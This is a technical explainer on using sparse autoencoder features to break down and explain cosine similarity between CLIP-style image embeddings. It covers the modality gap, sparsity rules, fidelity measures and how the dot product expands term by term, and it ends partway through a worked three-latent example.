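# Explaining why two images are close in a CLIP-style embedding space with sparse autoencoder features

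## Image embeddings, similarity scores and sparse autoencoders

Software that searches or sorts photographs often compares their embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network outputs for an image. Two images count as similar when their embeddings, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known source of such embeddings, and SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is a later model of the same kind. The similarity score from either model doesn't show why two images are close. One way to find out is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of learned parts.

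*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) searches ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, for the images closest in CLIP's space to a photo of an Irish police car. The nearest is another Irish police car and the second nearest is a British one. Both results look sensible, but it is hard to say what the model matched on. The markings, the lettering on the doors, the body of the car, the camera angle, the street behind it, or any mixture of these could have produced the same similarity score.

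That number is the cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones. Length drops out, so most software rescales every embedding to length 1 first, and the cosine is then just the dot product. For such unit vectors the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), which means that ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same order.

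### What the training asks for

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. One encoder handles images, another handles text, and a linear projection maps the output of each into a shared space. A training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. The loss for the images is

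−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is the embedding of its text, and τ is a learned temperature. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text among all those in the batch. A second term uses the probability of the right image given each text, and training minimises the average of the two terms. The temperature ends up at 1/100, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences in cosine. A text whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes SigLIP, which replaces this comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of each image–text pair.

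Neither loss contains the product of two image embeddings. Two images end up close only because training pulled them towards one set of similar texts and pushed them away from another. Web captions mention whatever their writers cared about, such as a dog's breed, a town, a brand or a mood. Training doesn't define similarity as having the same object, colours or style.

Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Eslami and de Melo (2024) argue in *Mitigate the Gap* that an image–text loss alone does not give distances between images any meaning. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) call the problem "intra-modal misalignment". They found that image search improved when they first converted the query image into a text-like embedding. The conversion made little difference with SLIP, whose training adds an image–image loss, so they concluded that the lack of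 this loss caused the misalignment.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) disputes this on two grounds. First, in a d-dimensional space, an image's cosines with d texts whose embeddings are linearly independent give d equations in d unknowns, with a single solution. The image–text scores therefore determine every image's position, and with it every image–image score. Second, the paper adds a control that the earlier work lacked. On an easy set of cat and dog photos, CLIP's retrieval score is 99.3 with text queries and 87.1 with image queries, but DINOv2, which learns from images alone, scores only 81.8 with image queries. Because DINOv2 shares the shortfall, a missing image–image loss cannot explain it. The paper instead attributes it to ambiguity in the task, since a cat photo and a dog photo may have much else in common and an image query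 does not specify which resemblance counts.

Herzog and Wang also projected CLIP embeddings onto the directions along which the names of object classes vary most, and compared images only in that subspace. Average retrieval performance over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3 for one of the larger CLIP models. On driving photos, the same projection made retrieval worse, by 2.3% for weather labels and 1.0% for time-of-day labels. The full similarity score therefore reflects both object identity and other properties, and discarding the other properties helps or hurts depending on what the searcher wanted.

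I think the control experiment favours Herzog and Wang, though they say they have not ruled out misalignment. Their algebra is also compatible with the point about captions, because image–image scores can follow entirely from image–text scores and still match no single human idea of similarity.

### The common mean

Unrelated images typically score well above zero in CLIP. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photos of everyday scenes from MSCOCO with CLIP's vision transformer and compared every photo with every other, about 12.5 million pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05.

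The reason is that the embeddings share a large common part. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, looked at the embeddings before the rescaling to length 1 and found that the images lie on an ellipsoidal shell whose centre is far from the origin. Write m for the average image embedding and x̃ for what is left of x after subtracting it. The dot product of two embeddings is then

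x · y = ‖m‖² + m · x̃ + m · ỹ + x̃ · ỹ

For unrelated images, the last three terms average to zero, but ‖m‖² remains for every pair. Levi and Gilboa report that the length of m is 0.94 times the typical size of the deviations. If all embeddings were equally long, the average cosine would be 0.94² / (1 + 0.94²), or about 0.47, which agrees with the figure Liang and colleagues measured.

Because of the two middle terms, an image whose embedding lies close to the mean direction scores high with nearly every other image. Levi and Gilboa found a correlation of 0.9998 between an image's cosine with the mean and its average cosine with all the other images. A photo can therefore be a near neighbour partly because it is generic.

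The baseline varies with the model and the images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of around 0.3 on MSCOCO, lower than the 0.47 above. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds stronger crowding in medical images, which are less varied than everyday photos. Anyone judging whether 0.6 is a high score has to measure the average on their own collection.

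The usual remedy is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the average embedding μ and rescaling, so that x becomes (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖. Bhalla and colleagues found that the average cosine then falls to zero. Centring also changes what the score measures, because it now compares how two images differ from the average. In a collection of only police cars, the average would contain most of what makes a police car, so the centred score would largely exclude it.

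### The modality gap

Text embeddings also have a common mean, which is different from the image mean. This separation of images and texts into different regions of the shared space is called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the two means, with all embeddings at length 1. Levi and Gilboa could tell MSCOCO images from captions without error using only two of the 512 coordinates. *BiCLIP* (2026) reports a gap in SigLIP as well, and Herzog and Wang found nearly the same gap in SigLIP 2, whose training also includes an image–image objective.

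The cause of the modality gap is still unsettled. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the two encoders, whose embeddings occupy separate narrow cones before any training, and to the contrastive loss, which then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes the suspected causes, including the separate starting cones. A gap remained after training, which suggests that contrastive training itself creates one. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and concludes that a mechanistic one is still missing.

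The modality gap does little harm when comparing two images, because both embeddings lie on the same side of it. But it puts image–text and image–image scores on different scales, so 0.3 may be a good match between a photo and a caption but an ordinary one between two photos. The gap becomes a practical problem when someone uses text embeddings to name the features an SAE has found in images. Narrowing it after training is a risky fix because this can make the model perform worse, as shown in experiments reviewed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025).

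### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes an embedding x, turns it into a much longer list z that consists largely of zeros, and rebuilds the embedding from that list. In the basic form that Zaigrajew and colleagues set out,

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, the encoder and the decoder, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

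‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large set of embeddings. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of z and multiplies the sum by λ, so every bit of activity has a price, and the network does best to pay it only where the reconstruction improves enough in return.

Each position in z is a latent. Its value for a given image is its activation, which is zero or positive and measures how strongly the latent is present. Each latent also owns one column of W_dec, its decoder direction, the arrow that it adds to the reconstruction for each unit of activation. Written out for m latents,

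x = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + r

where the d's are the decoder directions, together called the dictionary, and r is the residual, the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to rebuild. If the dictionary happened to contain a latent for chequered markings, it would have a high activation for the police cars and zero for most other photos. Nobody supplies such meanings during training. The SAE sees only embeddings, and people work out afterwards what a latent responds to.

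Using SAEs with 6,144 latents on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photos, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that raising the sparsity penalty λ from 0.001 to 0.003 increased the share of activations at zero from 55% to 65%. The share of variance that the SAE missed rose from 0.2% to 0.4%. Even the sparser SAE has more than 2,000 active latents per image, which is far too many to read through, so some SAE variants limit the number directly.

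The usual justification for explaining the 768 numbers of that experiment's embedding with 6,144 is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in it is typically about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. If an image contains 20 concepts of equal strength, each with its own random direction, they add an error of roughly 0.036 × √20, or 0.16 of full strength, to the reading for an absent concept, which is tolerable. With 400 concepts the error would reach 0.72, making present and absent concepts hard to tell apart. Superposition therefore works as long as each image contains only a few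 of the many concepts that the model can represent.

If CLIP stores concepts this way, a single coordinate of its embedding will usually mix many of them, and no set of 768 axes can give each concept its own. An overcomplete dictionary can, because it has more directions than the space has dimensions. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), SAEs range from twice to more than a hundred times the size of the embedding. The approach belongs to an older field, sparse dictionary learning, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes as writing signals as sparse combinations of elements from such a dictionary. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same embedding as a sum. The sparsity penalty selects one, but it may not match how CLIP organises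 images.

### What an explanation has to supply

A complete explanation of why two images match states which latents are involved, how much each contributes to the similarity score, and what each means. If a list of shared latents leaves out the amounts, readers can't tell the main reasons for the match from the minor ones. They also need the meanings. If latent 3552 accounts for a tenth of a score, that doesn't help them until someone looks at the images that activate it most and finds, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did for their latent 3552, that they show people smiling. Even a well-chosen name isn't evidence that the latent affected the score.

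The more common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions of each image that affect the score. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, argue that such maps give little insight into whether texture, shape or colour is driving similarity. Suppose the map for the two Irish police cars highlights the door panels. The paint, stripes, lettering and door shape all occupy the same pixels, so the match could be on any of them. Covering the door and scoring the pair again does not separate them, because the cover hides them all. Lighting and camera angle are not confined to a particular part of the picture, so a heat map has no specific region to highlight when the images match on either.

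Roberts and colleagues work on the embedding instead. They subtract one latent's contribution from one image's embedding, measure how much the similarity changes, do the same for the other image, and add the two changes. They repeat this for every latent and rank the latents by the total. Crops from the images that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to. They then draw a separate heat map for each of the top latents to show where its concept appears in the two photos.

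## Choosing the layer and the dictionary

The first choice in explaining a similarity score with an SAE is which vectors to decompose. These can be the final embedding, which enters the score directly, or the intermediate vectors that the image encoder computes for small patches of the image. The second choice is whether to learn the dictionary from data or take it from a list of words. A learned dictionary also needs a rule that keeps the activations sparse.

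### The final embedding or the patches

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the picture into square patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch. ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, plus a class token that gathers information about the whole picture. Each of its twelve layers can update every token using information from the others. After the last layer, the model projects the class token from 768 numbers down to a 512-number embedding.

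An SAE on the final embedding expresses each image's embedding as a sum of decoder directions plus a small residual, so the similarity score, which is the dot product of two embeddings, splits into terms that belong to particular latents. However, the final embedding has no spatial layout, so a latent for chequered markings can be active without any indication of where in the photo the markings are.

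Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, put their SAE further back. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and takes in all 197 tokens as they leave layer 11. Since every patch token has a position, the activations of one latent across the patches form a rough mask over the photo. One of their latents, for example, is active on the patch that shows a dog's nose. To get a single number for latent s in a whole image, they count the patches where its activation h exceeds a small threshold τ:

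a[s] = number of patches j with hⱼ[s] > τ

They use this to compare two photos of hens in different settings. One latent is active in both, and its mask covers the bird in each. Latents for yellow and for a net are active in only one photo. This is close to what a reader would want from an explanation of a match, because it shows which concept the photos share and where it appears in each.

But the count doesn't measure how much a latent contributes to the similarity score. Suppose the sky fills 80 patches in each of two police-car photos and the police crest fills two. The sky's count is then forty times the crest's, whatever either of them adds to the final embedding. Another full layer, a normalisation and the projection come between layer 11 and the score, and the class token may pick up much or hardly any of what a patch contains. The only way to find a latent's effect on the score is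 to remove it at layer 11, run the rest of the network again and measure the change. Lim and colleagues run this kind of experiment for classification. For a similarity score, the effects of single latents would generally not add up to the total, because the remaining steps are nonlinear.

An SAE at an earlier layer also passes its reconstruction errors on to later layers. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff et al., 2026) tested a publicly released SAE from the Prisma toolkit, which works on the layer-11 class token of a smaller CLIP model. Replacing that token with its reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. That is a mild loss for a classifier, which only has to get the top class right, but the same error could matter more in search, where two results' scores can differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

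The final embedding is a better place than the patches to divide up a similarity score. Patches are useful afterwards for showing where a concept appears in the image. However, using an SAE for each gives two dictionaries, and the user has to establish that the hen latent in one corresponds to the hen latent in the other. Roberts and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing a separate heat map for each top latent of the final embedding.

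### A learned dictionary or a list of words

A learned dictionary fits the embeddings closely but comes without names. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* reverses this. It takes the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large web collection of images with text, and drops near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector, and these vectors serve as the dictionary. For each image embedding x, the method then solves

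minimise ‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every entry of w at least zero

where the columns of C are the word vectors and w holds the weight of each word. Because of the modality gap, the method first centres images and words separately and rescales them to length 1. The experiments use a λ that leaves 5 to 20 words per image. There is no SAE to train, and every direction has a name from the start. The method describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, for instance, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

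Bhalla and colleagues' word list leaves out much of the embedding. Zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class name whose text embedding is closest, still works well on the rebuilt embeddings. But the cosine between an embedding and its reconstruction was often no better than with 15,000 random directions. They think this is because CLIP also encodes properties such as lighting and camera orientation, which the list is not meant to cover. Those properties contribute to the similarity score even though a classifier can do without them. If two police cars match partly on camera angle, that part of the match may end up in the residual, the part the words don't explain, which can be larger than the contribution of any word on the list. The decompositions do capture some photographic properties, including "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

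The dictionary also lacks terms for some rare things. Many ImageNet classes are animals that one or two common words don't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Results improved when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary.

SpLiCE and SAEs both assume that CLIP roughly adds concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and embedding the result. For ImageNet photos, the best-fitting weighted sum of the two separate embeddings used weights of 0.48 and 0.45, which is nearly a plain average. Its cosine with the true embedding was 0.76, which left about 42% of the squared length (1 − 0.76²) unexplained. Some of that may come from the blank space and the smaller pictures, but addition is still only an approximation to what CLIP does with a scene.

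Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, also use a word list but give up on rebuilding each embedding exactly. They argue that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so a sum of word vectors can't fully reproduce an image. Their method, GRACE, starts from the cosine between the image and every word. A small network scales down the irrelevant words, and a softmax turns the rest into weights w that add up to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

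x̃ = wᵀCQ

where the rows of C are now the word vectors and Q is a learned rotation (possibly with a reflection) that leaves the angles between words unchanged. One term of the training loss is

‖Z̃Z̃ᵀ − ZZᵀ‖²

The rows of Z are the original embeddings in a batch, scaled to length 1, and the rows of Z̃ are their reconstructions. Each entry of ZZᵀ is therefore the cosine similarity of one pair, and the loss grows when reconstruction changes that similarity. SpLiCE and ordinary SAEs fit one embedding at a time, so their training doesn't take pairs into account. In principle, this makes GRACE the word-based method best suited to explaining similarity.

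The results are more mixed. In ConVisBench, people rate how similar two videos are in aspects such as action, objects and location. A distance between GRACE's word weights reached an average rank correlation of 0.563 with these ratings, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE's weights. When Peirone and colleagues used the rebuilt embeddings instead of the weights, GRACE dropped to 0.415, below SpLiCE at 0.447 and the original model at 0.517. These figures measure agreement with people, which a method can raise by discarding parts of the model's similarity that people would ignore. An explanation of the model's score still has to account for those parts. On ImageNet, the faithfulness score, which measures how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original model's predictions, was 60% for GRACE and 51% for SpLiCE, so both lose much of the original model's behaviour.

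Another problem with using GRACE to explain pairs is that part of its loss pulls together the word weights of samples with the same category label and pushes the others apart. In the video version, the labels come from the dataset and describe each clip's scenario. Two kitchen videos may therefore share concepts in GRACE partly because training made their word weights similar, whether or not the underlying model embeds them close together. The words can also mislead. For example, the entry "casio g", apparently a fragment of a watch's name, is among the strongest concepts for ImageNet's cassette players and oscilloscopes.

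Qin and colleagues instead train CLIP so that the embedding itself is sparse. They widen the final projection of a ViT-L/14 model from 768 to 55,296 dimensions, put a ReLU after it and keep the contrastive loss. In their two large models, 0.66% and 0.47% of the dimensions are active. Only dimensions active in both images contribute to their dot product, and each contribution is positive. With no residual and no cross terms between different latents, this is the cleanest method in this group for explaining a pair.

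This approach requires training a new model, though. Qin and colleagues trained on 2.2 billion image–text pairs for about six epochs. The less sparse of their two models averaged 75.6% on six classification sets, slightly above the 75.1% of an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It did worse at retrieval on MSCOCO, where it ranked the right photo for a caption first 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of each picture, which would hurt matches that depend on the background. Its explanations also apply only to its own similarity scores, so somebody with a million photos already indexed by ordinary CLIP would have to embed them all again and accept different neighbours.

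An SAE is therefore the sensible default for an existing collection of CLIP or SigLIP embeddings. SpLiCE is still useful for a quick first look because it needs no training and its output is immediately readable.

### Three sparsity rules

The basic SAE combines ReLU with the L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁, and this penalty distorts the activations. Take an embedding that contains a single concept of strength a, along a decoder direction of length 1. For an activation z the loss is

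(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty lowers every activation by the same amount, which is called shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, a strong concept's activation falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and a weak one's from 0.2 to 0.1.

Shrinkage has a larger effect on a similarity score, because the activations of the two images are multiplied. If both photos contain the strong concept, its product falls from 1.0 to 0.81. For the weak one it falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a loss of three quarters. An L1 dictionary therefore tends to understate the many weak concepts that two images share. A trained encoder won't follow this formula exactly, since it applies the same weights to all images, but Zaigrajew and colleagues find shrinkage when they plot the highest activations of their ReLU SAEs.

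TopK drops the penalty and limits the number of active latents instead:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, so no sparsity penalty shrinks the remaining activations. But k is the same for a photo of a blank wall and a photo of a crowded market. Latents that rarely make the top k also get little training, and some stop activating. Zaigrajew and colleagues count 335 of these dead latents, about 5%, in the SAE with 6,144 latents and k = 64, and 6,590, more than a quarter, in the one with 24,576 latents and k = 256.

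The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains with several values of k at once:

loss = α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + αₕ‖x − x̂ₕ‖²

Each x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ strongest latents, where kᵢ increases with i. The strongest 64 latents have to give a passable reconstruction on their own, the strongest 128 a better one, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Uniform weighting sets every α to 1. Reverse weighting gives the smaller k's more influence, which leads to sparser activations. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the TopK step and keep only the ReLU, so the number of active latents can vary from image to image.

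Training already rewards short lists of latents, which helps because people read only the top of the list. But the shortest list in these experiments had 64 latents, still far more than anyone would show a user.

### Fidelity results on CLIP

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested them on ImageNet. Their first measure is the unexplained variance, which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared length of the centred embeddings. Their second is the cosine between an embedding and its reconstruction. If the reconstruction has the best possible length, the unexplained variance is about 1 − cos². A cosine of 0.997 then leaves 0.6% of the variance unexplained, while 0.912, which also sounds high, leaves 17%.

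The third measure is about neighbours. Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) compares the embeddings with the SAE's activations. For images i and j, let aᵢⱼ be the dot product of their embeddings, minus the average dot product of i with all images, and let bᵢⱼ be the same quantity for their activations. The numerator is

Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ, over pairs where j is among the 10 nearest neighbours of i in both spaces

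and the denominator rescales it so that perfect agreement would give 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues compute it on 10,000 random images. Anyone who reimplements it should know that their printed formula sums the denominator over all pairs. Neighbours make up only 0.1% of pairs, so scores around 0.8 would be very hard to reach that way. Their code probably restricts the denominator to neighbours too.

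The number of active latents in this table is calculated from the reported share of zeros. For 6,144 latents with reverse weighting, that share is 0.829, so about 1,050 latents are active (0.171 × 6,144).

| Sparsity rule | Latents | Active per image | Unexplained variance | Cosine | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 6,144 | 490 | 18.5% | 0.928 | 0.727 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 6,144 | 2,160 | 0.4% | 0.998 | 0.781 |
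| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 24,576 | 5,380 | 1.1% | 0.995 | 0.619 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 6,144 | 1,050 | 0.7% | 0.997 | 0.809 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 12,288 | 1,430 | 0.5% | 0.998 | 0.801 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weighting | 24,576 | 1,790 | 0.3% | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 6,144 | 1,550 | 0.2% | 0.999 | 0.848 |
| Matryoshka, uniform weighting | 24,576 | 2,260 | under 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.850 |

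Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the activations preserve neighbours. The clearest case is a ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001 and 24,576 latents, which misses only 0.4% of the variance but has a CKNNA of 0.493. If the dictionary contains many similar directions, two nearby images can activate quite different sets of latents and still have close reconstructions. A list of shared latents would then miss much of what the images have in common, which is a serious fault when the list is meant to explain the match. On this evidence, the Matryoshka SAEs are a much safer choice than a ReLU SAE with a large dictionary.

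To explain the police-car match, Zaigrajew and colleagues show the top eight concepts of each retrieved image, which is 0.8% of the 1,050 active latents. Those eight may account for far more than 0.8% of the similarity, because activations vary a lot in size, and the researchers attribute the weak ones to reconstruction rather than meaning. But a reader can't tell how much of the similarity the list accounts for unless someone adds up the contributions.

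A larger dictionary doesn't shorten the list either. Going from 6,144 to 24,576 latents with reverse weighting raises the number of active latents per image from about 1,050 to 1,790, even though the share of zeros also rises, from 0.829 to 0.927. Papers also use "L0" in opposite ways, with Zaigrajew and colleagues using it for the share of zeros and Qin and colleagues for the number of active latents.

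The table omits the TopK results because the paper's sparsity figures are inconsistent with k. With k = 64, at most 64 of 6,144 latents can be active, so the share of zeros must be at least 0.990. The paper prints 0.950, which would mean about 307 active latents. For k = 256, the minimum is 0.958 and the paper prints 0.900, or about 614 active latents. The evaluation may have left out the TopK step, as it does for the Matryoshka SAEs, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The paper also appears to contain copying errors, since its k = 64 results for 24,576 latents match those for 12,288 except in the number of dead latents.

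TopK with k = 256 has the highest CKNNA of the 6,144-latent SAEs, 0.874, and leaves 1.1% of the variance unexplained. If those figures are right, it preserves neighbours better than either Matryoshka variant and has a much shorter list of active latents. But if the test ran with 614 active latents, the figures are for a different SAE from the one in the label. For short lists, it would be safer to train a TopK SAE and measure it than to rely on the published figures.

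TopK SAEs trained on images handle captions poorly, and the gap is so large that a bookkeeping error is unlikely to account for all of it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave image-trained SAEs captions instead of photos, TopK with k = 256 reached a cosine of 0.742 and a CKNNA of 0.088, while the Matryoshka SAE with reverse weighting reached 0.971 and 0.775. This weakness is tolerable if the dictionary only has to compare images. But TopK looks like a poor choice if texts are to go through the same SAE, for example to search by a phrase and explain the results.

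### Preparing the embeddings

The recipe of Zaigrajew and colleagues is a reasonable starting point:

1. Centre the image embeddings on the image average and, if texts are involved, the text embeddings on the text average.
2. Multiply everything by one constant, so that the average length is √n for n dimensions. For 768 dimensions that is about 27.7.
3. Set the offset b_pre to the geometric median of the embeddings (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them) and start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.
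4. Keep every decoder direction at length 1 throughout training.

Once the common mean is subtracted, the latents only have to account for differences between images, and the explanation applies to the centred score. The constant in the second step puts embeddings from different models on a similar scale, so settings such as λ transfer more easily. Using the same constant for every image preserves the differences in length that remain after centring, whereas SpLiCE removes them by rescaling each embedding to length 1.

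Unit-length decoder directions make activations comparable between latents. Without them, a latent with an activation of 2 and a direction of length 0.5 would add as much to the reconstruction as one with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1. An L1 penalty would also become ineffective, because the SAE could halve the penalty without changing its output by halving all its activations and doubling the length of its directions.

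Training takes little compute by current standards. Zaigrajew and colleagues used one A100 graphics card, batches of 4,096 embeddings and 30 passes through the data, or 20 for the largest dictionary. Whoever applies the SAE later has to use the same averages and constant as in training, because averages computed from a new collection would shift every input and change which latents are active.

### What to require of a dictionary

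Published averages come from ImageNet, and results may differ on a collection of X-rays or product photos. A dictionary should therefore be tested on the collection it will explain. Each test is quick once the embeddings exist.

The first test of a dictionary is how well it preserves the similarity scores. This test compares the cosine of the originals with the cosine of the reconstructions on a few thousand pairs that the SAE has not seen in training, including many close neighbours. Average reconstruction quality is a weak guide to this. A cosine of 0.997 between each embedding and its reconstruction means that each reconstruction is about 4.4 degrees off. In the worst case the two errors add up, and a pair with a true score of 0.50 could come out anywhere between 0.36 and 0.63. Typical errors will be far smaller, since most residuals point in unrelated directions, but how small has to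 be measured. The error must be well below the difference that needs explaining. If the Irish police car scores 0.03 higher than the British one, a dictionary with a typical error of 0.03 can't explain the order.

The next test is to count how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours by the original embeddings stay in the top ten by the reconstructions, and then by the activations. If the reconstructions preserve the neighbours but the activations don't, the dictionary can still be used to divide up a similarity score, but its lists of shared latents will be unreliable.

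Unexplained variance is mainly useful for detecting problems with the preprocessing or the training settings. Matryoshka SAEs leave less than 1% of the variance unexplained on CLIP ViT-L/14, so a result of 5% or 10% on similar embeddings suggests such a problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues report no comparable figures for SigLIP, which they leave for future research.

It is better to count the active latents per image and the dead latents directly than to convert a published percentage. If more than a thousand latents are active per image, the explanation should include the share of the score that the displayed latents cover. The smallest dictionary that passes these checks is a reasonable starting point. In the Matryoshka results with reverse weighting, quadrupling the number of latents left CKNNA at 0.81 and added about 740 active latents per image. The chosen SAE should also be trained a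 second time from a different random initialization, because two runs can learn different latents from the same embeddings.

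## Dividing a similarity score among latents

When an SAE rewrites two embeddings as sums of decoder directions, their dot product becomes a sum over pairs of latents, plus a part that belongs to no latent. Most of the pairs consist of two different latents. The available rules for dividing the score differ in how they treat these mixed pairs and the part without a latent, so the same dictionary and the same two photos can produce different explanations.

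### Expanding the dot product

Write the embeddings of images A and B as

x = m + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + r

y = m + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + s

The a's and b's are the activations, the d's are decoder directions of length 1, and r and s are the residuals. The vector m is the same for every image. It is the average embedding subtracted before training plus the SAE's learned offset b_pre. If training also multiplied the embeddings by a constant, the activations and b_pre need dividing by it first. Multiplying out gives

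x · y = ‖m‖² + Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ)(m · dᵢ)  (mean terms)

 + Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ  (same-latent terms)

 + Σ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), over all i ≠ j  (cross terms)

 + r · y + x · s − r · s  (residual terms)

The mean terms can make up most of the score. For embeddings of length 1, the squared length of the average embedding m equals the average cosine over all pairs, which Liang and colleagues measured at 0.47 for CLIP on everyday photos. That constant would make up 78% of the score for a pair with a cosine of 0.60. Through the other mean term, a latent whose direction has a positive dot product with m raises the score even when only one of the two photos activates it.

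People usually mean the same-latent terms when they say that two images share a feature. Each of these terms is zero unless both images activate the latent.

A cross term arises when A activates one latent, B activates another, and the two directions aren't perpendicular. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues found this when comparing collages of four small pictures. Only one collage contained a truck, but removing the truck latent from that collage still lowered the similarity. They attributed this to a car in the other collage, since trucks and cars share wheels, windows and a chassis. Their dictionary had only ten latents, which made such overlap more likely, but they expect it in larger dictionaries too.

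Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average cosine of only 0.002 to 0.003 between the decoder directions of their CLIP SAEs with 6,144 latents. They suspect that some of this overlap comes from latents for similar concepts, such as different numbers. Even such small overlaps can add up across many pairs. If two images each have 1,050 active latents, there are about 1.1 million pairs, of which at most 1,050 match a latent with itself. If all activations were equal and the average cosine among the active latents were 0.002, the cross terms would add up to about twice the largest possible same-latent total. Real activations are far from equal, and active latents may overlap more or less than average, so the cross terms have to be measured for each dictionary.

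The residual terms depend on how well the SAE reconstructs the embeddings. If it misses 17% of the variance and two near-identical photos have the same residual, r · s alone adds about 0.17 to their centred cosine, which no list of latents would show. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured the effect on rankings for SimLM, a text-search model. Their quality measure averages 1/rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. Replacing the embeddings with reconstructions that missed 11% of the variance lowered it from 0.411 to 0.371, and reconstructions that missed 19% lowered it to 0.328. Even with the worse SAE, the share of relevant passages in the top thousand fell only from 0.986 to 0.964. The residual therefore matters most near the top of the results, where small differences in score decide the order.

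### A three-latent example

Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length 1. The first two overlap, with d₁ · d₂ = 0.5, and the third is perpendicular to both. Image A has activations (3, 1, 0) and image B has (2, 0, 2). The mean and residual are zero for now. Each cell of this table is aᵢbⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), the term for one latent of A and one latent of B.

| | B's latent 1 (activation 2) | B's latent 2 (0) | B's latent 3 (2) |
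|---|---|---|---|
| A's latent 1 (activation 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A's latent 2 (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A's latent 3 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

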